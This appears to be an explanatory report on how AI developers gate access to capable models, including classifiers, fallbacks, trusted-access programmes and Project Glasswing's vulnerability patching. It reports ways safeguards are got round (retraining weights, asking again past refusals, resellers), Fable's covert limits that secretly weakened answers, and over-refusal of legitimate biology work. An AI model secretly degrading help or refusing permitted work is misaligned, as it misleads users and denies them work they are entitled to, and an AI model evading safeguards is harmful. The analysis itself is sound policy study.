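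Neither boundary stops people from listening to generated songs on the generator's own site instead of playing a record. Training on licensed music doesn't prevent this either, and may draw away more listeners if the licensed model is better than an unlicensed one. Musicians who aren't signed to a label face this competition without receiving a licence fee.

Streaming services are better placed to limit substitution, because songs from every generator have to pass through them to earn royalties. Deezer excludes AI tracks from its recommendations, including those from Suno and open-weight models and any that get out of Udio, and it doesn't need the generators' agreement. The policy depends on detection software, which will sometimes miss generated songs or flag human ones. When DistroKid recently cleaned up its catalogue, it removed some legitimate artists, who then struggled to get help from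 customer support.

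## How access to a model is gated

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can intervene before the model answers, as X could with Grok, whereas a streaming service can act on a generated song only after someone has made it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both used their control over their models to sell a restricted service to the public and a less restricted one to vetted customers.

### The case for keeping the model in one place

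In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for offering models through hosted services. Publishing a model's weights lets people copy the model as well as use it. A hosted service lets people use the model without getting a copy, and the provider can allow some uses and block others.

Developers who worried about misuse had usually asked which information to withhold. Shevlane thought this worked for facts such as medical records but not for technology, because people given partial instructions either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for harm as well as good. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive replies. Its makers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so only people who found a substitute for that code online could use the chatbot.

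Shevlane divides a developer's controls into use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering the model or building an unrestricted copy. Use controls don't last long without the others, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2, a large open-weight model, for under $200 of computing.

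OpenAI has tried two ways of limiting access to its models. In 2019 it at first released only the smaller versions of its text generator GPT-2, which it expected to write less convincing fake news. Shevlane calls this selective disclosure, since the small versions were worse at everything and OpenAI couldn't control what people did with them. In 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved customers send requests through an API. It allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It would probably have approved a customer's chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but not an open-ended one like ChatGPT, which OpenAI itself released in 2022.

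A hosted service also lets the developer change its mind about access. Shevlane's later summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them. A trial of a containment deal is worth running only if someone can stop it, which a developer can do if it still holds the weights.

He concedes that structured access has several drawbacks. Hosting a model costs money that a university laboratory may not have. Outside researchers can examine a hosted model less thoroughly than a downloaded one, and a developer that monitors for misuse also monitors legitimate users. Customers can use a model's answers to train an imitation, though limits on the number of requests make this slower. He spends the most time on the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run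 it.

### One request, step by step

A freelance security tester who wants a model to look for flaws in a client's software will find that an ordinary account has the standard safeguards. To relax them for an individual, OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The person must also be at least 18 and in a region OpenAI serves. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Without the security key requirement, a criminal who stole the tester's password would get the same relaxed safeguards.

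The tester must also accept terms of use. OpenAI permits security work only on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and it forbids approved customers from reselling their access or building it into a product for others. A model can't determine who owns a block of code from the code alone, so the permission rule depends largely on the tester's honesty.

Next, a smaller AI system called a classifier screens the request for signs of misuse. It also screens what the main model writes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifier as one of several defences. Anthropic also trains the main model to decline dangerous requests, so the model may still refuse a request that gets past the classifier.

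When the classifier fires, Anthropic's own apps answer with a weaker model and notify the user. A program that calls the model through the API receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has turned on this fallback, according to the technical report Anthropic published with the model.

In June 2026 Anthropic began logging all requests to its strongest models, along with the answers, and keeping the logs for 30 days. Reviewers need these logs to find some attacks that are spread across many requests, each of which looks harmless by itself. But business customers disliked handing over their data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that stores the logs on the customer's own cloud servers and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use the model with no data retention. Leaving logs and review to customers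 protects trade secrets but somewhat weakens containment, because if an employee misuses the model, the reviewers may be that employee's colleagues.

The last step is revocation. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion without a refund. Individuals in the security programme who stop meeting its requirements keep their accounts but go back to the standard safeguards. If someone fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule or explain the result. Revoking access doesn't take back answers the model has already given.

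### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative. Out of a million requests, it would produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
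| Let through | 1 | 989,901 |

About 100 flags are false alarms for each one that catches a harmful request, so a flagged request has only about a 1% chance of being harmful. A developer that closed an account at every flag would lose many honest customers. Passing the request to a weaker model is a much milder response.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms per catch. With the same classifier, though, the developer would have to require stronger signs of misuse before blocking a request, so more harmful requests would get through. If the share of harmful requests caught fell to 90%, the classifier would miss 10 in the million instead of 1. Anthropic instead accepts more false alarms. It blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so that a harmful request has to be better disguised to get past.

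Reviewing whole accounts helps distinguish attackers from innocent users. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only harmful requests, every account sends ten requests, and reviewers look at any account with three or more flags. An innocent account has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of collecting three flags by accident, so reviewers would find roughly one innocent user for each attacker. This works only if the classifier's mistakes are independent, and a virologist's ten questions may all set it off for the same reason. Identity checks help here because a developer that knows an account belongs to a vaccine laboratory can give less weight to its flags about viruses.

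A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests has a containment rate below 0.99, because attackers can try again. Someone who makes 100 separate attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Closing accounts after repeated flags reduces that chance, provided the same person can't open another. With the fallback, an attacker who fails can still get any help the weaker model will give, so blocking them withholds only the extra help the stronger model would have provided.

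### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic used these controls to create two products. In April 2026 it had shown a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, saying the model was too good at breaking into software for general release. On June 9 it released a successor to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to approved users as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

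Fable and Mythos cost the same, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and no Fable customer could get Mythos by paying more. X, by contrast, had offered its image generator to anyone who subscribed.

Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers encountered fallbacks more often. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, saw them on about 8% of its tasks. The makers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity.

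These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure, because the tests contain far more science than ordinary use does. Someone who used Fable to write business software might never see a fallback, while a biologist was in effect paying Fable's price for Opus. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. The fallback therefore kept much of the product's value for people whose questions Opus could handle. Opus could not replace Fable for harder research, which is partly why Anthropic chose it as the fallback.

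#### The limits nobody was told about

Fable's 319-page technical report also disclosed a different kind of restriction, under which the model would give less effective help to people doing frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. The passage, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, said that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that requests would not be passed to another model.

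Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that the covert limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to his tools in an underhand way. Within two days Anthropic apologised and said the affected requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others.

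Anthropic kept the safeguard secret because users can probe one they can see, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An attacker who sees that a request was blocked knows to try another wording, so the developer has to widen the classifier to compensate, and more harmless requests trigger it. A hidden safeguard can stay narrow. But an innocent researcher loses more from a secretly weakened answer than from a refusal, because they may build on it. They also can't complain about a false alarm they never learn of, so no one outside the company could have checked whether the 0.03% were the right people.

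Anthropic kept the restriction itself, saying that it didn't want to speed up rivals who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It also cited national security and its terms of service, which forbid customers to develop competing models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that adversaries might otherwise use Claude to improve their own chips. Mowshowitz called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic was entitled to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if its motive was partly competitive. This possible mix of motives makes the limit harder to assess than the one on biology, because blocking a rival's engineers may benefit Anthropic whether or not the danger is real, whereas blocking questions about viruses loses it customers.

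#### How the filters changed

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology because it couldn't yet separate dangerous work from useful work, which can look similar. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

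By August 7 Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about their symptoms or laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little. In June Anthropic had promised some of them access to Mythos within weeks. Later in the summer, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it had enrolled the first participants, and that other researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use Opus for now.

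Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the cybersecurity filter. In late June it added a classifier as part of ending a US export-control order that had taken both models offline, and it warned that routine coding would trigger false alarms more often. Fable 5.1 then reduced interventions by about 60% per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, partly because Anthropic began allowing the model to search for software flaws, though still not to write code to exploit them. A fall in the number of blocks can therefore mean that the classifier has become more accurate or that the developer now permits more. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

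The split was still in place when version 5.2 came out in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most apps the company sends flagged security questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a similar programme.

These access controls depend on Anthropic keeping the model's weights to itself. Anthropic said in its June technical report that a determined, highly capable state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it judged that such attackers were not making this a priority. It also did not expect the classifiers to stop every attempt to bypass them. It aimed to make bypassing them slow and expensive enough that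 it could detect an attack before anyone used the method widely.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI gave more people access sooner than Anthropic did. Its security programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April it added further tiers for customers willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when only about 40 organisations had Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into a Blue and a Red tier.

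For biology, OpenAI runs one programme for its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of life sciences models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for frontier work.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they must show | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Individuals: identity, paid plan, security key. Organisations: their security work and intended use | Fewer refusals on some general models |
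| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Need for advanced, authorised testing | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and some specialised cyber models |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, a research purpose that fits their mission, controls on staff | General models for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business agreement; US university labs by a separate route | Verified organisation and intended research | Older Rosalind model, with stricter monitoring |
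| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | As above, in more depth | Newest Rosalind model, for a limited set of organisations |

The freelance tester in the earlier example could join only Blue, because OpenAI doesn't take individual applications for Red. In late November, Blue members had fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards for them, so an individual who has passed every check still gets the strongest model with the public's restrictions. Organisations in Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and their requests must come from internet addresses registered in advance, so a stolen credential won't work from elsewhere. OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee admission.

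Some safeguards remain after approval. Under an earlier scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, vetted institutions could get more detailed answers on topics with both good and harmful uses, but the models still blocked anything related to making weapons. Checking someone's identity reveals little about their intentions, and a qualified microbiologist with a real university post could still be planning harm. This is presumably why the biology terms call for institutions to have channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for watching for threats from their own staff.

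The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Blue. It removed access from the people affected and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. It apologised and said the error was its own.

Legitimate scientists have complained about being shut out. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher reported that the models often refused even to debug code or summarise results. Another post, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, argued that the system favours selected institutions over ordinary academics in Brazil and elsewhere. Forum posts don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in June, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, so the complaint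 that only Americans can get in is overstated. But the special route for academic laboratories covers only universities in the United States. A small laboratory in São Paulo would need the backing of an institution with a business agreement, and a laboratory that can't get this can't use the model, even if its work is harmless.

### Companies as gatekeepers

A few companies thus decide which scientists and security workers may use some of the most capable tools in their fields. They write the criteria and can change them by posting new terms. They also sell the product, so they could favour large customers or restrict competitors and describe either choice as a safety measure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's hidden limits had strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped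 lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity on balance.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its own best model for frontier AI research while denying it to others. He proposed instead that the leading company stop using its top model for such research and let everyone else use it. That would remove the commercial motive for the restriction. But a rival could use the model to build a better one and so advance the frontier, which Howard thought his proposal would by definition prevent.

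Shevlane had anticipated the general complaint and replied that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others do. Publishing may not help the weak much either. Making handcuffs widely available doesn't spread the power to arrest people, and an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. These are good reasons to doubt that open release would share power evenly, but they don't show that a company should hold the power instead. A biologist whom OpenAI has turned away wants the freedom to use the model, which is exactly what Shevlane distinguishes from power.

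Competition partly limits a gatekeeper's ability to abuse its position, since a researcher refused by one company can try another. But an attacker can do the same, so the easier it is to switch suppliers, the less any one company's access restrictions can contain a risky capability.

Shevlane's more promising reply is that someone other than the developer could make the decisions. Governments could set the rules for access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or a neutral body could host models from many developers and apply one standard to all of them. Anthropic has called for regulation of frontier models that applies equally to every developer. It would benefit because its rivals would bear the same costs, but it would also lose control over some decisions.

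Toh and Jain's more detailed plan would have public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use or download a system in the learning tier, even anonymously. The exploration tier would serve research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the frontier tier, and the operator would log what they did. Regulators would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a developer could not get a virus-design system into the learning tier by calling it a teaching aid.

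Public criteria would give rejected applicants a basis for challenging the decision. But Toh and Jain classify whole systems, and would probably put a model with Fable's abilities in their frontier tier. Read literally, their plan would take it away from millions of people who use such models to write ordinary software. Anthropic's filters are crude, but they separate dangerous questions from safe ones within a single model, and a public standard would need to do the same.

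Governments already influence who gets access to a model. Anthropic developed its life-science programme in partnership with the US government, and at launch it offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States while it discussed wider access with officials. This means the company doesn't decide alone, but a virologist in Brazil has no more influence over the US government than over Anthropic. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers exchange data. Companies follow those rules voluntarily because equipment that doesn't follow them can't connect to other equipment. But a developer that ignored an access tier wouldn't be cut off in this way, and it might gain customers that other developers had turned away.

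## Project Glasswing and how long restricted access keeps its lead

Even if every careful developer turns an attacker away, the attacker can wait for someone to release an equally good model without restrictions. Limiting a model to trusted partners therefore delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what the partners do in the meantime. In the earlier mathematical model, the containment rate c falls as rivals catch up. But if the partners spend those months repairing the software that attackers could have used the AI model against, H falls too, and it stays lower after the restriction has stopped working. Anthropic has been trying this since April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing.

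### Who got the model, and on what terms

Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was good at hacking because it was good at coding. Anthropic said it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Nolan (2026) reported on launch day that Anthropic feared more large-scale attacks that year. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

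The 11 outside launch partners were Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose this second group mainly by how many other people depend on their code.

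The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Mythos 5. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, which made much of their use free. In most of the deals described so far, the side that wanted permission paid for it, whereas here the developer subsidised the participants. Another $4 million went to open-source security organisations. Three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sold access to the model through their cloud services.

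On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the project's expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

Once Fable 5 came out a week later, anyone could buy the model except for its unfiltered hacking ability, which was reserved for the partners. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program to make three tiers of access.

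### What the scans had found by May

The partners scanned their own software and within weeks had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, gave these figures for the serious ones:

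| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking. They found that 90.6% of the flags they checked were real flaws and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the second rate to all 6,202 flags and expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate is sound if the unchecked flags are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing flags, the true number is lower.

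The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked Anthropic to send everything. The 75 patches amount to 14% of the serious flaws reported, or 1.2% of those flagged. The 14% is a fairer measure of the maintainers' work, since they can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, but the 1.2% better describes how much safer the software had become. Few flaws had been patched across all severities, too. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a total of 1,596 reported in 281 projects, with 97 patched.

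### Why so few patches

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought it odd that almost nobody had patched the dangerous flaws, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details.

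Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of individual flaws, because attackers could use them. The industry usually waits 90 days after discovery before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic gave no total for how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. That number wouldn't help attackers, and it would show whether the head start was working where Anthropic most expected it to. Anthropic did report in its update that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

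Schneier's doubts about the model itself look weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, wrote that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* dates both jumps to April, so Anthropic was not the only company at the frontier.

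Anthropic said the patch count was low because finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report before a maintainer designs a patch. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also noted that most of the 90-day window remained and said it expected many more patches soon.

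VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's public ledger on September 8 and November 2. In those eight weeks, the number of findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, but the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, called the figures damning.

The ledger probably understates the fixes. VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic later counted 629 patched out of 5,087, or 12%. Most of the 37,966 findings had also never reached a maintainer. Still, 12% is low more than seven months into the project, when the 90-day window had already closed for everything reported in the spring.

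Checking candidate flaws also remained slow. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 by October. The new service scans a project's code for free if its maintainers sign up, but they have to sort through the results themselves.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By contrast, Anthropic's outside reviewers had judged 6,009 of 6,376 findings valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). One project is weak evidence about the rest, and a maintainer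 may have a stricter definition of a vulnerability than a reviewer. But assessing each report he rejects takes time Stenberg could have spent on a patch.

The original terms now look lopsided. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million to groups that support open-source security, but the volunteers who write the patches turned out to be in short supply. Many partners use some of their credits to write patches, but mostly for their own code.

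### How far behind open-weight models are

Testers measure the lead by giving open-weight and closed models the same tasks. They find the first closed model that did about as well as a new open-weight model, then count the months between the two releases.

In July, AISI did this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. AISI also tested whole attacks on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

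CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, likewise found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. By October Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, and *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put it six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In May, Epoch had estimated an average lag of four months across all abilities.

Some estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* puts the general gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models on questions like those in a published test, which raises their scores more than their ability. If so, the private tests give a better estimate of the gap.

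A lead of about six months in cybersecurity fits most of this evidence, but that estimate may not apply to Mythos Preview. AISI matched the open models with closed ones released before April, and it warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

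CSIS reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber, which has similar abilities, within weeks of Mythos Preview's appearance. But OpenAI also limited access to selected companies and agencies, so defenders kept their head start. An open-weight release of a similarly capable model would end that head start, and built-in refusals would hardly slow attackers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model AISI tested, sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

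Outsiders have also breached or copied restricted access to AI models, so the real lead can be shorter than the release dates suggest.

Each new closed model gives defenders another head start before they have cleared the backlog from the last one. On December 1, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Defenders then had to prepare for a stronger class of attack while thousands of flaws from the spring were still unpatched.

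### What six months is worth

Suppose defenders know of 1,000 critical flaws when the head start begins, and each month they fix 5% of those that remain. They fix 50 in the first month and about 48 in the second. After six months they have fixed 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of the flaws. If they instead fix 15% of the remainder each month, they have fixed 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%, after six months.

| Length of lead | Fixed at 5% a month | Fixed at 15% a month |
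|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 19% | 48% |
| 6 months | 26% | 62% |
| 10 months | 40% | 80% |

The speed of patching matters more than the length of the lead. Ten months of patching at the slower rate fixes less than four months at the faster rate, and a slow team would need about 19 months to do what a fast team does in six. An extra month of secrecy therefore helps less than it seems if nobody is available to write patches.

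Anthropic's counts give a rough estimate of the actual patching rate in open-source software. Maintainers had patched 97 flaws by late May and 629 by November, or about 100 a month. Over the same period, the number of flaws they knew about but had not patched grew from roughly 1,500 to 4,500. They were therefore patching about 3% of the known, unpatched flaws each month, which is below even the slow rate in the table. At 3% a month, they would fix only 17% of those flaws during a six-month lead. The estimate covers flaws of all severities, and it may be too low because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it and many reports were recent.

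Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so at least some of the work that Glasswing was meant to bring forward did not require the restricted model.

A flaw also counts as fixed in the table once a patch exists, but a patch protects only the computers that install it. If defenders patch 62% of the flaws and the average patch reaches 70% of computers, a typical computer is protected from only about 43% of the flaws.

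The patch can even increase the risk for everyone else. In an open-source project, the corrected code is usually public before the update reaches users, and an attacker who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was. Epoch AI tested this in October with GLM-5.3. The model used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six releases, which cost about $1,000 each and would have needed only one click from the victim.

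Long delays before publication also use up the lead. A 90-day window takes up half of a six-month lead. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The 30-day limit is due to begin in January 2027. The shorter deadlines give maintainers a stronger reason to patch quickly. If maintainers are too overloaded to do so, though, attackers will learn about unpatched flaws up to two months sooner.

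Waiting is also risky because other people may find the same flaw. Between September and November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck thinks this is because the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Some of these flaws may also have been known before Anthropic's scans. But if honest researchers can find a flaw without Mythos, attackers probably can too.

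### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 3, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the effects on defenders. He said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

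Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, much of it originally written for companies to test their own defences. They ran it on "cheap, capable open models" or on access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

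People can get around a restriction through resellers or open models. A developer that discovers a customer reselling access can close the account, and the identity checks and usage logs described earlier make this easier, but nobody can cut off access to an open model. Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of a single attempt with the closed model.

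The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. Restricting Mythos does little to prevent these attacks, because the attackers don't need a model that good, and a patch doesn't help an organisation that has left a key exposed.

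This could mean that the restriction has worked, and criminals haven't carried out the more sophisticated attacks it was supposed to delay because they lack the model for them. It could also mean that such attacks were never going to be common while easier ones still succeeded. VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws is also ambiguous, because patches may have arrived in time or the flaws may have been of little use to attackers.

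### Partners and outsiders

The partners got subsidised use of the best available tool and could repair their own products before competitors or criminals had anything similar. The security companies among them, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, could also study the next generation of attacks before their rivals. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at one partner bank. Other banks had only public models. CSIS describes US federal agencies and companies around the world rushing to get access.

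Some of the benefit reaches people outside Glasswing. When the maintainers of Linux or a web browser fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is the best argument for choosing partners by how widely their code is used, and most of the launch partners easily meet that standard.

Project Glasswing doesn't help with software used only by an organisation outside the project. A regional hospital's booking system may contain flaws that Mythos would find in an hour, but no partner has a reason to scan it. As the big targets become harder to attack, criminals may turn to such hospitals.

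The hospital also has to install the fixes that other organisations release. The NCSC's chief technology officer has warned of a coming "patch wave", The Record reported, in which every organisation will have to install a rush of updates quickly. A hospital that needs three months to test and install an update will spend much of that time running software whose flaws attackers can easily work out from the published fix. It can end up more exposed than it was before the partners started their work.

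Whether exclusion has harmed the hospital overall depends on the alternative. If Anthropic had released an unfiltered Mythos in April, the hospital and its attackers would have got the model on the same day. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, thinks openness favours defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The critic's argument is stronger for most organisations, since few have engineers like Hugging Face's. So the restricted release was probably better for the hospital than an open one, but a place in the programme would have been better still.

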